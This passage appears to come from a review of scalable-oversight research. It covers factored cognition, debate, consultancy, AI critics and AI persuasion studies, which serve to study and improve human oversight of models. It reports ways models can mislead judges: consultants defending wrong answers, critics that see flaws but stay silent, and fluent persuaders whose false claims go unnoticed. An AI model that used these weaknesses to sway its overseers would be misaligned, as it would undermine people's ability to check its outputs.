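Little also tried a longer chain, in which workers transcribed 30 medical insurance forms. To protect patients' privacy, no worker saw a whole completed form. One group drew boxes around the fields of a blank form, a second labelled the boxes, and a third typed out the handwriting in one box at a time. The boxes covered 61 of the 64 fields, but only 41 of the 62 labels were correct and unambiguous. The program treated agreement between two submissions as confirmation, but in one case the same worker had drawn both boxes.

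### Find, fix and verify

Workers who edit a whole paragraph tend to do too little or too much. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, describe one who corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of mistakes and another who replaced one word with ten synonyms in a row. Their rule of thumb was that about 30 per cent of the results of open-ended tasks are poor. Soylent is an add-in for Microsoft Word that tries to get reliable editing out of such workers by dividing each edit into three jobs. To shorten a paragraph, it goes through these steps:

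1. **Find.** Ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The program keeps any passage that at least two of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Five workers see the paragraph with one passage highlighted. They can rewrite only that passage, or say that it could go altogether.
3. **Verify.** Five workers who did not take part in the second step look at all the rewrites and flag those with bad grammar or a changed meaning. The program drops any rewrite that a majority flagged.

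Finding problems and fixing them are separate jobs because a lazy worker who is free to choose will fix the easiest problem. If given only one passage, even a lazy worker has to deal with a problem that others found.

On five test documents, Soylent cut the text to between 78 and 90 per cent of its original length, at an average cost of $1.41 a paragraph. The verifiers were less effective than the design suggests. Of 126 rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical, and the verifiers removed 19 of those along with 15 grammatical ones, though they may have been right to remove some of the 15 for changing the meaning. That left 92 rewrites, 18 of them ungrammatical, so checking reduced the ungrammatical share from 29 per cent to 20 per cent.

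Proofreading went better than shortening. Bernstein and colleagues counted 49 errors in another five texts. The workers found 33 and fixed 29, even though 28 of the 62 corrections they proposed were ungrammatical. One likely reason for the better result is that the verifiers had the easier job of picking the best of several corrections, which can work as long as one of them is good. In shortening, they had to decide whether each rewrite was acceptable, as an overseer must when looking at a single AI output.

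Some mistakes arose only when workers' edits were combined. In one case, a technical sentence described two parts of a key in matching phrases, each with a name in brackets. One worker cut the bracketed name from one phrase, and another cut the main wording from the other. Each cut was reasonable on its own, but neither worker could have known that together they would leave the phrases mismatched.

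### When the plan has to change

Find-Fix-Verify relies on a programmer who knows in advance which steps the job will take. That is reasonable for shortening a paragraph, but harder for building a website. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine followed 22 workers in six online teams, each with a web development project and a preset plan for it. The plans helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from adapting when something unexpected came up. The researchers suggested that complex work always needs such adaptation, in which case a fixed workflow cannot do it, however well designed. In slides from the same year, Bernstein (2017) argued that the source of crowdsourcing's leverage also keeps it from producing complex, open-ended results.

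The same group's answer was to organise a crowd like a company. Their earlier paper, *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, reported that small teams of specialists finished design prototypes, courses and animations in half the work time of self-managed teams when software passed work along a chain of linked tasks. Flash organisations, the next version, gave people roles and managers and let them change the plan and the division of labour as they went. Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'* describes three trial projects, all of which the organisations completed: an app for sending patient information from an ambulance to the hospital, a web tool for planning workshops, and a storytelling card game.

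An experiment in *Experimental Studies of Human Behavior in Social Computing Systems* (Mao, 2015) also supports letting people coordinate. It varied the size of teams that were mapping reports of a natural disaster. Members of larger teams each put in less effort, and people working independently produced more raw output, but the teams more than made up for this by coordinating.

These successes are hard to apply to oversight. Members of a flash organisation know what they are building and can ask a colleague why a part looks odd, whereas in factored cognition each person has to do useful work from a small fragment. Success with a shared goal and open conversation is little evidence about whether people can work that way.

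### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought's first large experiment of this kind was a relay. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require some mathematics and a working program. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and started writing code. After ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and code, and the relay continued until someone had the right answer, which the website could confirm.

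The players spent 48 hours in total, starting 40 problems and solving four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could have solved 32 problems in the same time.

That comparison is unfair to the relay. The 48 hours of work amounted to 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem. The average problem therefore received 72 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players. Ought acknowledged that it had spread its volunteers thinly and had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. It concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay, and that practice might help.

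In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on one problem about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code marked the first digit of each number as unused instead of used, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in the ten minutes each player had.

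One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The turns that worked were those where an earlier player had left a self-contained request, such as one for a fast test of whether a number is prime, which the next player could write without knowing what it was for. But writing such a request requires understanding the problem well enough to see what it needs, and few players could gain that understanding within the time limit.

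### From dividing the work to dividing the evaluation

Ought moved on to trees of sub-questions. In March 2019 it changed direction again, from factored generation, where the group produces the answer, to factored evaluation, where it only checks one. Ought gave four reasons in an update that year:

- If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding their skill out of small steps.
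- Checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku.
- Trees for any interesting task became extremely large. Ought could keep them manageable by letting an expert answer for a whole branch and having an adversary look for the branches where that went wrong. By then it was close to factored evaluation anyway.
- A model that cannot copy people exactly needs to know which of its imperfect attempts are better. A record of people solving a problem does not supply that, but a procedure for comparing answers does.

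The new experiments used album reviews from Pitchfork, a music magazine. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, never the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one, much as in debate. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge, under the same limits, decided which reply to believe. That judge could ask further questions, which went to other judges. The experts could mislead the judges in any way except by misquoting the review.

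Evaluation also required large trees of sub-questions. One evaluation ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, without reaching a verdict on the original question. The text being evaluated was a magazine review that one person could have read in a few minutes. Ought then had the experts agree to follow only one path through each tree, which is also how debate reduces the judge's work.

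Ought had also hoped that players would discover good questioning strategies by trying to win. Players found some tricks, but most were specific to the rules of the game or to album reviews. Ought's own employees also struggled to devise strategies, and none of those they considered seemed sufficient alone. Separately, a careless mistake such as misreading one quotation could let the dishonest expert win. Ought said it had not shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these texts, and decided to start again with smaller trees and several judges per step.

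### One step of an argument at a time

The smaller trees led to Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the most carefully reported of these experiments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then argued for it with several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to rebut each step.

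In the setup Ought called depth 2, each participant saw one step. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations. Others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all its subclaims were true. At depth 1, participants saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims, and at depth 0 they saw the claim alone. The experts' view of the whole review served as the ground truth.

The analysis covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 were false. It included 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them at depth 2. A depth-2 tree had about four steps, each with seven or eight judgements.

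To turn these judgements into a verdict, Ought used a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if every step passes. A step passes if a chosen percentile of its judgements exceeds a threshold. If four people put a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent and the median is 25 per cent. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that are accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80 per cent.

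| | Depth 0 (claim only) | Depth 1 (quotations) | Depth 2 (subclaims and quotations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the procedure accepted 11 claims, of which 10 were true, a precision of 0.91. There were 24 true claims in total, so its recall was 0.42. It judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim.

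The precision rests on very few cases. If two more false claims had passed, it would have been 10 out of 13, or 0.77, below Ought's cut-off. The columns also don't cover quite the same claims. The first two add up to 51, although Ought said it had restricted the analysis to 49. The two extra claims could account for much of the small gap between depths 1 and 2, and Ought said it could not tell from its results whether those depths differ.

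A more serious problem is that Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, and then measured performance on the same data. The depth-0 column shows how much this can inflate the results. Judges at that depth saw only the claim. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 right. Yet the search found settings that gave them perfect precision, because they accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

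Other settings at depth 2 gave worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With these settings, the procedure let through eight of the 25 false claims according to Ought's summary figures, or nine according to its case-by-case list. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy was 0.55. The only alternative that came close, with an accuracy of 0.67, used nearly the same settings as the best one.

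The best-performing settings, the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent, are unusual. With seven or eight judgements, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest one, so a single sceptical judge could cause a whole argument to be rejected. This helped because participants tended to believe what they read. Their average estimates for most false claims were above 50 per cent, so using an ordinary average would have led to more of those claims being accepted. Adding judges would require new settings. If 30 people judged each step, the lowest estimate would usually be lower, and the same threshold would reject many more true claims.

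Ought also read through the arguments that the procedure had wrongly accepted or rejected. In one, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting evidence was that the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which was meant as a comment on their maturity. Other remarks across the review made their age clear, including one that a character was a college graduate, but the second expert could rebut only with short quotations, and none was long enough to include all of these remarks. In another case, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a banned film was reaching audiences abroad. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad its political statement was spreading, but the reviewer actually cared about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap between the subclaims and the main claim, and the second expert couldn't point it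 out because no quotation from the review would have shown it.

Some true claims were rejected for a related reason. A reviewer can make a film sound good by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever calling it good. Each sentence is weak evidence by itself, so an expert who has to choose a few quotations can't convey the effect of the whole passage. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 wrong rejections. In eight, the experts who wrote the claims and arguments had made mistakes.

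Ought proposed letting rebutters explain themselves and building larger trees. Larger trees would leave more room for indirect evidence, but the weakest-link rule would then apply to more steps, and errors already compounded badly with four. The sample was also favourable, since Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments and were told to pick claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Commenting on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the philosopher and programmer Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups.

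### Whether crowd work is a fair test

A defender of factored cognition could discount much of this evidence. Paul Christiano's idealised version of it, called HCH, is an endless tree of people who consult copies of the same arrangement. In a 2019 post, *HCH is not just Mechanical Turk*, William Saunders, who later worked on the claim-tree study, warned against imagining those people as crowd workers who answer questions with common sense. They might instead follow a detailed manual that a team of researchers spent a long time preparing. Saunders was mainly concerned with why such a system would be safe, but his point also affects what it could do. If the system's ability comes mostly from the manual, an experiment that gives untrained people a page of instructions doesn't test that ability.

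The argument holds for some of the failures. Soylent's rule that 30 per cent of open-ended work is poor describes work by people who earn a few cents per task and want to finish quickly. There is no reason to expect the same figure from trained and motivated people. The claim-tree judges disagreed widely, but Ought suspected its instructions were unclear, and a better manual could fix that.

More careful workers would still have failed where context was missing. The relay players were volunteers who could program, and the bug survived because none of them could see enough in ten minutes. The rebutters in the film study knew exactly what was wrong with some of the arguments but could not fit it into a quotation. A manual could tell people to pass on more context, as some relay players learned to do with labels and summaries, but the next person would then have more to read, and the players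 had already run out of time for reading.

Saunders's argument defends factored cognition against the crowdsourcing results by relying on a manual that nobody had yet managed to write. At Ought, months of play and the efforts of its own staff had not produced a strategy that worked reliably for reviews of a single album. One way to test the argument would be to give the same participants the same trees, some with a thoroughly developed manual and some without. Ought's published experiments don't include that comparison.

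### Giving the parts to models

In 2021 OpenAI tried the idea on something much longer than a review. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, with training judgements from people who had not read them. The division of labour was simple:

1. Software cuts the book into short sections, and the model summarises each one.
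2. The model joins neighbouring summaries and summarises those, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book.
3. During training, people write example summaries and compare the model's attempts at a single step. Someone judging a step low in the tree reads a section of the book. Someone judging a step higher up reads only the summaries that went into it.
4. The developers train the model on those examples and comparisons, using a reward model as in RLHF.

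People supervised one small step at a time and the model did the thousands of repetitions, so people never had to carry out a whole tree, which Ought's participants had been unable to do. Nobody had to work out how to divide the problem either, because a book can be cut anywhere and every step is the same kind of task.

To test whether good individual steps produced a good summary of a whole book, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and write a summary. The readers also rated the model's summaries on a seven-point scale. About 5 per cent of the model's summaries got 6 out of 7, roughly the average for the human-written ones, and about 15 per cent got 5. Most were clearly worse, and they often read like a list of events.

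Wu, Ouyang and colleagues attributed some of the errors to dividing the text into parts. The model was given a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for a woman's hand, and it reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. A person checking the summary against the same passage could easily have approved it. Similarly, a detail that looks trivial early in a detective story may later solve the murder. If the model has already left that detail out of a summary, checking later steps against the summary cannot restore it.

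Since then, researchers have given models more of the jobs that crowds used to do. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to turn crowd procedures, including Soylent's text shortening, into sequences of calls to a language model. It recommends some devices that Little tested, such as collecting several independent attempts when variety matters. Newer research on dividing up checks has also relied on models, as in the 2026 simulations by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc. Because a model can repeat a small check thousands of times without fatigue, such studies can measure how a procedure behaves at a larger scale than Ought could reach, but not how often a person would get the same check wrong.

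## Experiments in which one non-expert judges a stronger expert or model

In another group of experiments, one person works on the whole question, which nobody did in Ought's experiments. That person has access to a model or an expert who knows more about the question, and the researchers measure how often the person reaches the right answer.

### A person and a model on the same questions

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first test of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used four-option multiple-choice questions from two datasets. MMLU contains exam questions, from high-school to professional level, that most people lack the knowledge to answer. QuALITY contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story,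 so on this task they were limited by time rather than ability. The datasets' answer keys stood in for live experts.

A data-labelling company recruited ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting freely with an Anthropic model, and then another 100 without it. The analysis leaves out one person per task who beat the model and did far better alone than the other four (84 per cent against 57 on the exams, 89 against 49 on the stories). This is defensible because the design calls for non-experts, but it removes the two people the model was least likely to help.

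| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

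On both tasks, one person using the model beat the model's best score by about ten points. The votes were weighted by each person's confidence. Participants found that the model was good at facts but bad at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat in between, to keep the model from just producing justifications for its earlier answers.

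No participant reached the experts' level, and participants were overconfident. On the exam questions, the answers with the highest combined confidence, 99 per cent, were right only 81 per cent of the time. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which someone overseeing a model on an open question could not do. This probably had little effect on the scores, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

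### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts to find out what the participants had been doing. On the exam questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they did not consult the model at all. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, from a replication with a stronger model. Longer conversations might have been expected to help if clever questioning explained the gain. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others.

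A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exams. Someone who scores 57 per cent on four-option questions, guessing when they have no idea, really knows about 43 per cent of the answers. Suppose they give those answers themselves and copy a model that is right 57 per cent of the time on the rest:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.755

The participants scored 75.4 per cent, close to the calculated figure. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. But the calculation shows that a person and a model together can score higher than either alone, even if nobody checks any answers.

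It also shows why the strategy stops helping as the model becomes more accurate. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the same person would score about 97 per cent, and would lose that two-point gain if one in 20 of the answers they thought they knew was wrong.

The transcripts are inconclusive, because hard questions lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use, which would produce the same pattern. The explanation also does not fit the reading task, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants could not know the plot of an unfamiliar story in advance, but they had the text. They asked the model for a quotation, or picked an unusual word from its answer, and searched the story for it. The best evidence in Bowman and colleagues' experiment that people can check a model therefore comes from the task in which they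 could look things up.

### Checking a model that is usually right

The team then ran two studies of its own, choosing questions so that participants would know few of the answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, describes the first in detail. The team recruited 192 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 using the tactics that had seemed to work in the earlier experiment, then answered again. The researchers had arranged the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of every four.

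Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75 per cent. The preprint gives enough detail to explain the four-point difference. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but rejected its answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

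Participants checked the model in only 40 of the 72 successes, by catching it contradicting itself or working out the answer by probing it in several ways. In another 20, the model gave the correct answer when the participant asked, although it had got the question wrong earlier. In the remaining 12, participants learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, asked someone else or apparently entered the opposite of what they meant.

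Half of the participants first read two arguments by a model, one for each option. They were right 73 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the other half. The arguments helped most when the model's own answer was wrong. But the overall difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and neither group was more accurate than the model.

In the second study, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

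The guided group got 73 per cent right and the other group 74 per cent. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so hours of research were no better than accepting its answers. One reason may be that most of the guidance was poor. Specialists reviewed the questions the model had suggested for its wrong answers and thought only 39 per cent would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Several wrote that they had searched for something that contradicted the model, found nothing and took this as support, which may explain the added confidence. Failing to find an objection is some evidence that an answer is right when the searcher knows the field well, but a beginner with 20 minutes to spend on the law of hearsay will usually fail to find one whether or not it exists.

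Participants leaned towards the model less strongly when it was wrong, so their judgement had some value. But it was not good enough to improve on a model that was wrong a quarter of the time, and a better model would leave them fewer errors to find.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find the objections themselves, whereas in a debate an opponent who knows as much as the first speaker raises them. Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text did no better with both arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension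 Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

These judges could only read what the two sides had written. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let them take part. The questions came from the hardest part of the QuALITY collection and concerned science-fiction stories that the judge never saw. Two debaters had read the story, and each defended one of two answers. The debate went like this:

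1. The judge reads the question and states how likely each answer seems.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument of up to 750 characters. They can include up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marks as genuine.
3. The judge updates the probabilities, and can ask questions or tell a debater what still needs proof.
4. The debaters reply to the judge and to each other. The cycle repeats until the judge decides to stop. Each extra round costs the judge a few points, to discourage endless debates.

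The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for one answer. Half of the consultants had to defend the wrong answer, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50 per cent.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. They needed fewer rounds in debates, an average of 2.7 compared with 4 in consultancies, and saw only 3.5 per cent of the story. The researchers estimated that flaws in the questions capped the possible score at about 92.5 per cent.

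An opponent seems to help because it can quote evidence that a dishonest consultant would withhold. In just over half of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of the failed debates, by contrast, the honest debater had overlooked good evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after the first round, before anyone could answer a lie. This lack of time to answer lies may help explain why the short debates in the earlier experiments achieved so little.

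The result may not carry over to crowd workers, few of whom would know the tricks of debate from both sides. The 19 participants included 12 members of a university debating team, and they took turns as judges and debaters. The researchers also added consultancy four months into the experiment, so the debate and consultancy judgements differ in who took part and how much practice they had had. The difference between 84 and 74 per cent is only moderate evidence of a real effect (p = 0.04).

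When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. The model rarely produced the right quotation and often repeated itself. As a consultant, it was also unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer. Judges were then right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when it defended the correct one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate would become more useful as models learned to argue, because skill seemed to make debates more informative and consultancies more dangerous.

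Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) supported that prediction in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again hid the story from the judge, but used stronger models as debaters and selected their arguments for persuasiveness. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, but Recchia and colleagues, reviewing the same experiments, note that judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and were right less often.

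All of these experiments created the knowledge gap by withholding a document, which makes the gap unusually easy to close. Any English-speaking adult can understand a sentence from a story, so once the honest debater quotes the decisive one, the judge knows what the expert knows. Someone who cannot follow a proof gains much less from seeing its decisive line. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks in such experiments when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that debate helps partly by giving the judge evidence from it.

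Researchers at New York University also ran pilots of debates about computer code, where the judge lacks the skill to assess the answer, but the pilots failed. This is weak evidence, since the debaters or the choice of questions may have been at fault. Still, it means that the good results come from debates about stories the judge could not read.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong feelings. They recruited 34 judges who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The correct answers came from experts who had checked the claims against journal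 articles.

Here the gap arose because the model, GPT-4o, had reference sources that the judges did not, and because many of the judges started out believing a wrong answer. Each session had three rounds, in which a judge could question either two debaters or one consultant. As before, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for the mainstream judges but less than 5 points higher for the sceptics, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

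Much of the benefit came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Consultants who argued against a judge's correct answer talked the judge out of it about half the time. Debate showed no such advantage in correcting confident mistakes. Among judges who began confident and wrong, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42 per cent after a consultancy, though that difference too could be chance.

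### A weak opponent for debate

How strong these results look depends on the baseline debate is compared with. A consultant who is wrong half of the time represents the worst case, an adviser who may be trying to deceive, rather than an ordinary AI system, which chooses its own answer and is usually right. Researchers call consulting the ordinary kind of system open consultancy. It is much harder to improve on, as participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies found. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

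The experiments with stories and COVID-19 claims suggest that an opponent protects a judge from an adviser who has been told to mislead. They do not show that a person with two debaters would be right more often than the model alone. A developer who mainly fears deception may care more about the protection, but one who wants accurate labels for training needs to know whether the person would be more accurate than the model.

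### Critics that point out flaws

A judge may not need a full debate. Raters can instead assess one output alongside a model's list of its flaws. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their model wrote critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. These raters could read the source text, so they would have missed the flaws mostly through inattention.

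Two years later McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to harder material, computer code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code that another model had written. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. But it tended to report bugs that did not exist, which can lead a reviewer to reject good code. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A similar human contribution is hard to find in the Upwork study. The CriticGPT reviewers, however, were programmers and could test a complaint against the code.

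According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of Saunders's findings, larger models write better critiques, but their outputs are also harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could detect a flaw without mentioning it. Critiques therefore help a rater only if the critic both detects the problem and reports it, and the rater still has to tell real problems from invented ones.

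The research guidance in the Upwork study, a more recent attempt at the same kind of help, had no benefit. It gave people questions to look into instead of stating what was wrong. A rater who reads the critique "this loop never ends" knows where to look and what to look for, but a rater asked whether any exceptions to the hearsay rule apply still has nearly all of the work to do, and may do it badly without legal training.

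### What AI judges add

Elasky and colleagues tested critics in a setting where the judge's only disadvantage was skill. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a coloured-grid puzzle. An equally strong critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model, which could see the full problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the pairing with the largest skill gap, the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5 per cent. Software checked the solutions, so the ground truth was unusually reliable.

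They compared these judges with others who heard only the proposer defend its own solution. This baseline is a form of open consultancy, so it avoids the weakness of the baseline in the earlier experiments. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

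In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from the critic than it had before. It would note that the critic disagreed without investigating further. The experiment included only five pairings, and the two conditions were always present or absent together, so it can't show which matters more.

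Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave almost all the benefit. If this were true of human judges, they would have much less to read.

AI judges may not be a reliable substitute for human judges. The models in this experiment differed greatly in how readily they checked an objection, and the results don't show which of them a person most resembles. Even when Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the background and beliefs of their human participants, the AI judges were right after 78.5 per cent of debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people. A developer who relied on these AI judges would have overestimated the accuracy of human judges by about eight percentage points. In other cases a developer could underestimate how much debate helps people, since Carro and colleagues found that human judges gained from debate when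 weaker AI judges mostly did not.

AI judges are good for narrowing down what to test. They can work through thousands of cases in which one feature changes at a time, which would be very expensive with people. Elasky and colleagues' result is a reason to test whether a critique without a rebuttal is enough for a human judge.

### A persuader who outperforms the experts

Michael and colleagues expected debate to improve as models became better at arguing. Models have since become better than people at arguing, at least in writing. In June 2026, researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere released a study of AI and human persuaders. A later version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

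In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuaders were AI models, ordinary crowd workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, or elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and prizes went up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

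Coaching, which let debaters see what the AI would have written at any moment in their old conversations, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI's normal replies ran to 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

The most plausible explanation is that the unrestricted AI made more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the restricted one. False claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

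This is a problem for anyone who oversees a model by chatting with it, because the conversations resemble consultancy, in which one persuader argues one side and nobody objects. People in that position apparently cannot rely on sensing that something is wrong. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later, but a rater records a preference label within minutes, when the effect is strongest.

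The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is much weaker evidence about a judge who hears both sides, because it never had two persuaders compete for the same person and the policies it used had no correct answer. In a debate between two copies of a model, both sides can produce 37 claims, so speed and volume favour neither. The outcome then depends on whether the debater defending the truth is more convincing than an equally fluent debater defending a falsehood, which comparing AI with humans cannot show.

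The study matters for how a debate is set up. A human expert arguing against an AI would be at a disadvantage unless the rules limited length and speed, as the 750-character limit in the story debates did. Limits would also help the judge, because an honest opponent can expose one false claim but not 20 in a reply that the judge will read to the end. The genuine quotations in those debates also protected the judge by providing evidence that did not depend on trusting either debater.

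In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders were more convincing overall when they argued for the truth, but this advantage depended strongly on confidence and did not appear in every analysis. Part of it may have come from concessions, because persuaders assigned to a false position conceded much more often and usually lost when they did. A debater trained to win would presumably learn not to concede, so the honest side would lose whatever part of its advantage came from concessions.

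## Experiments in which panels of judges vote or deliberate

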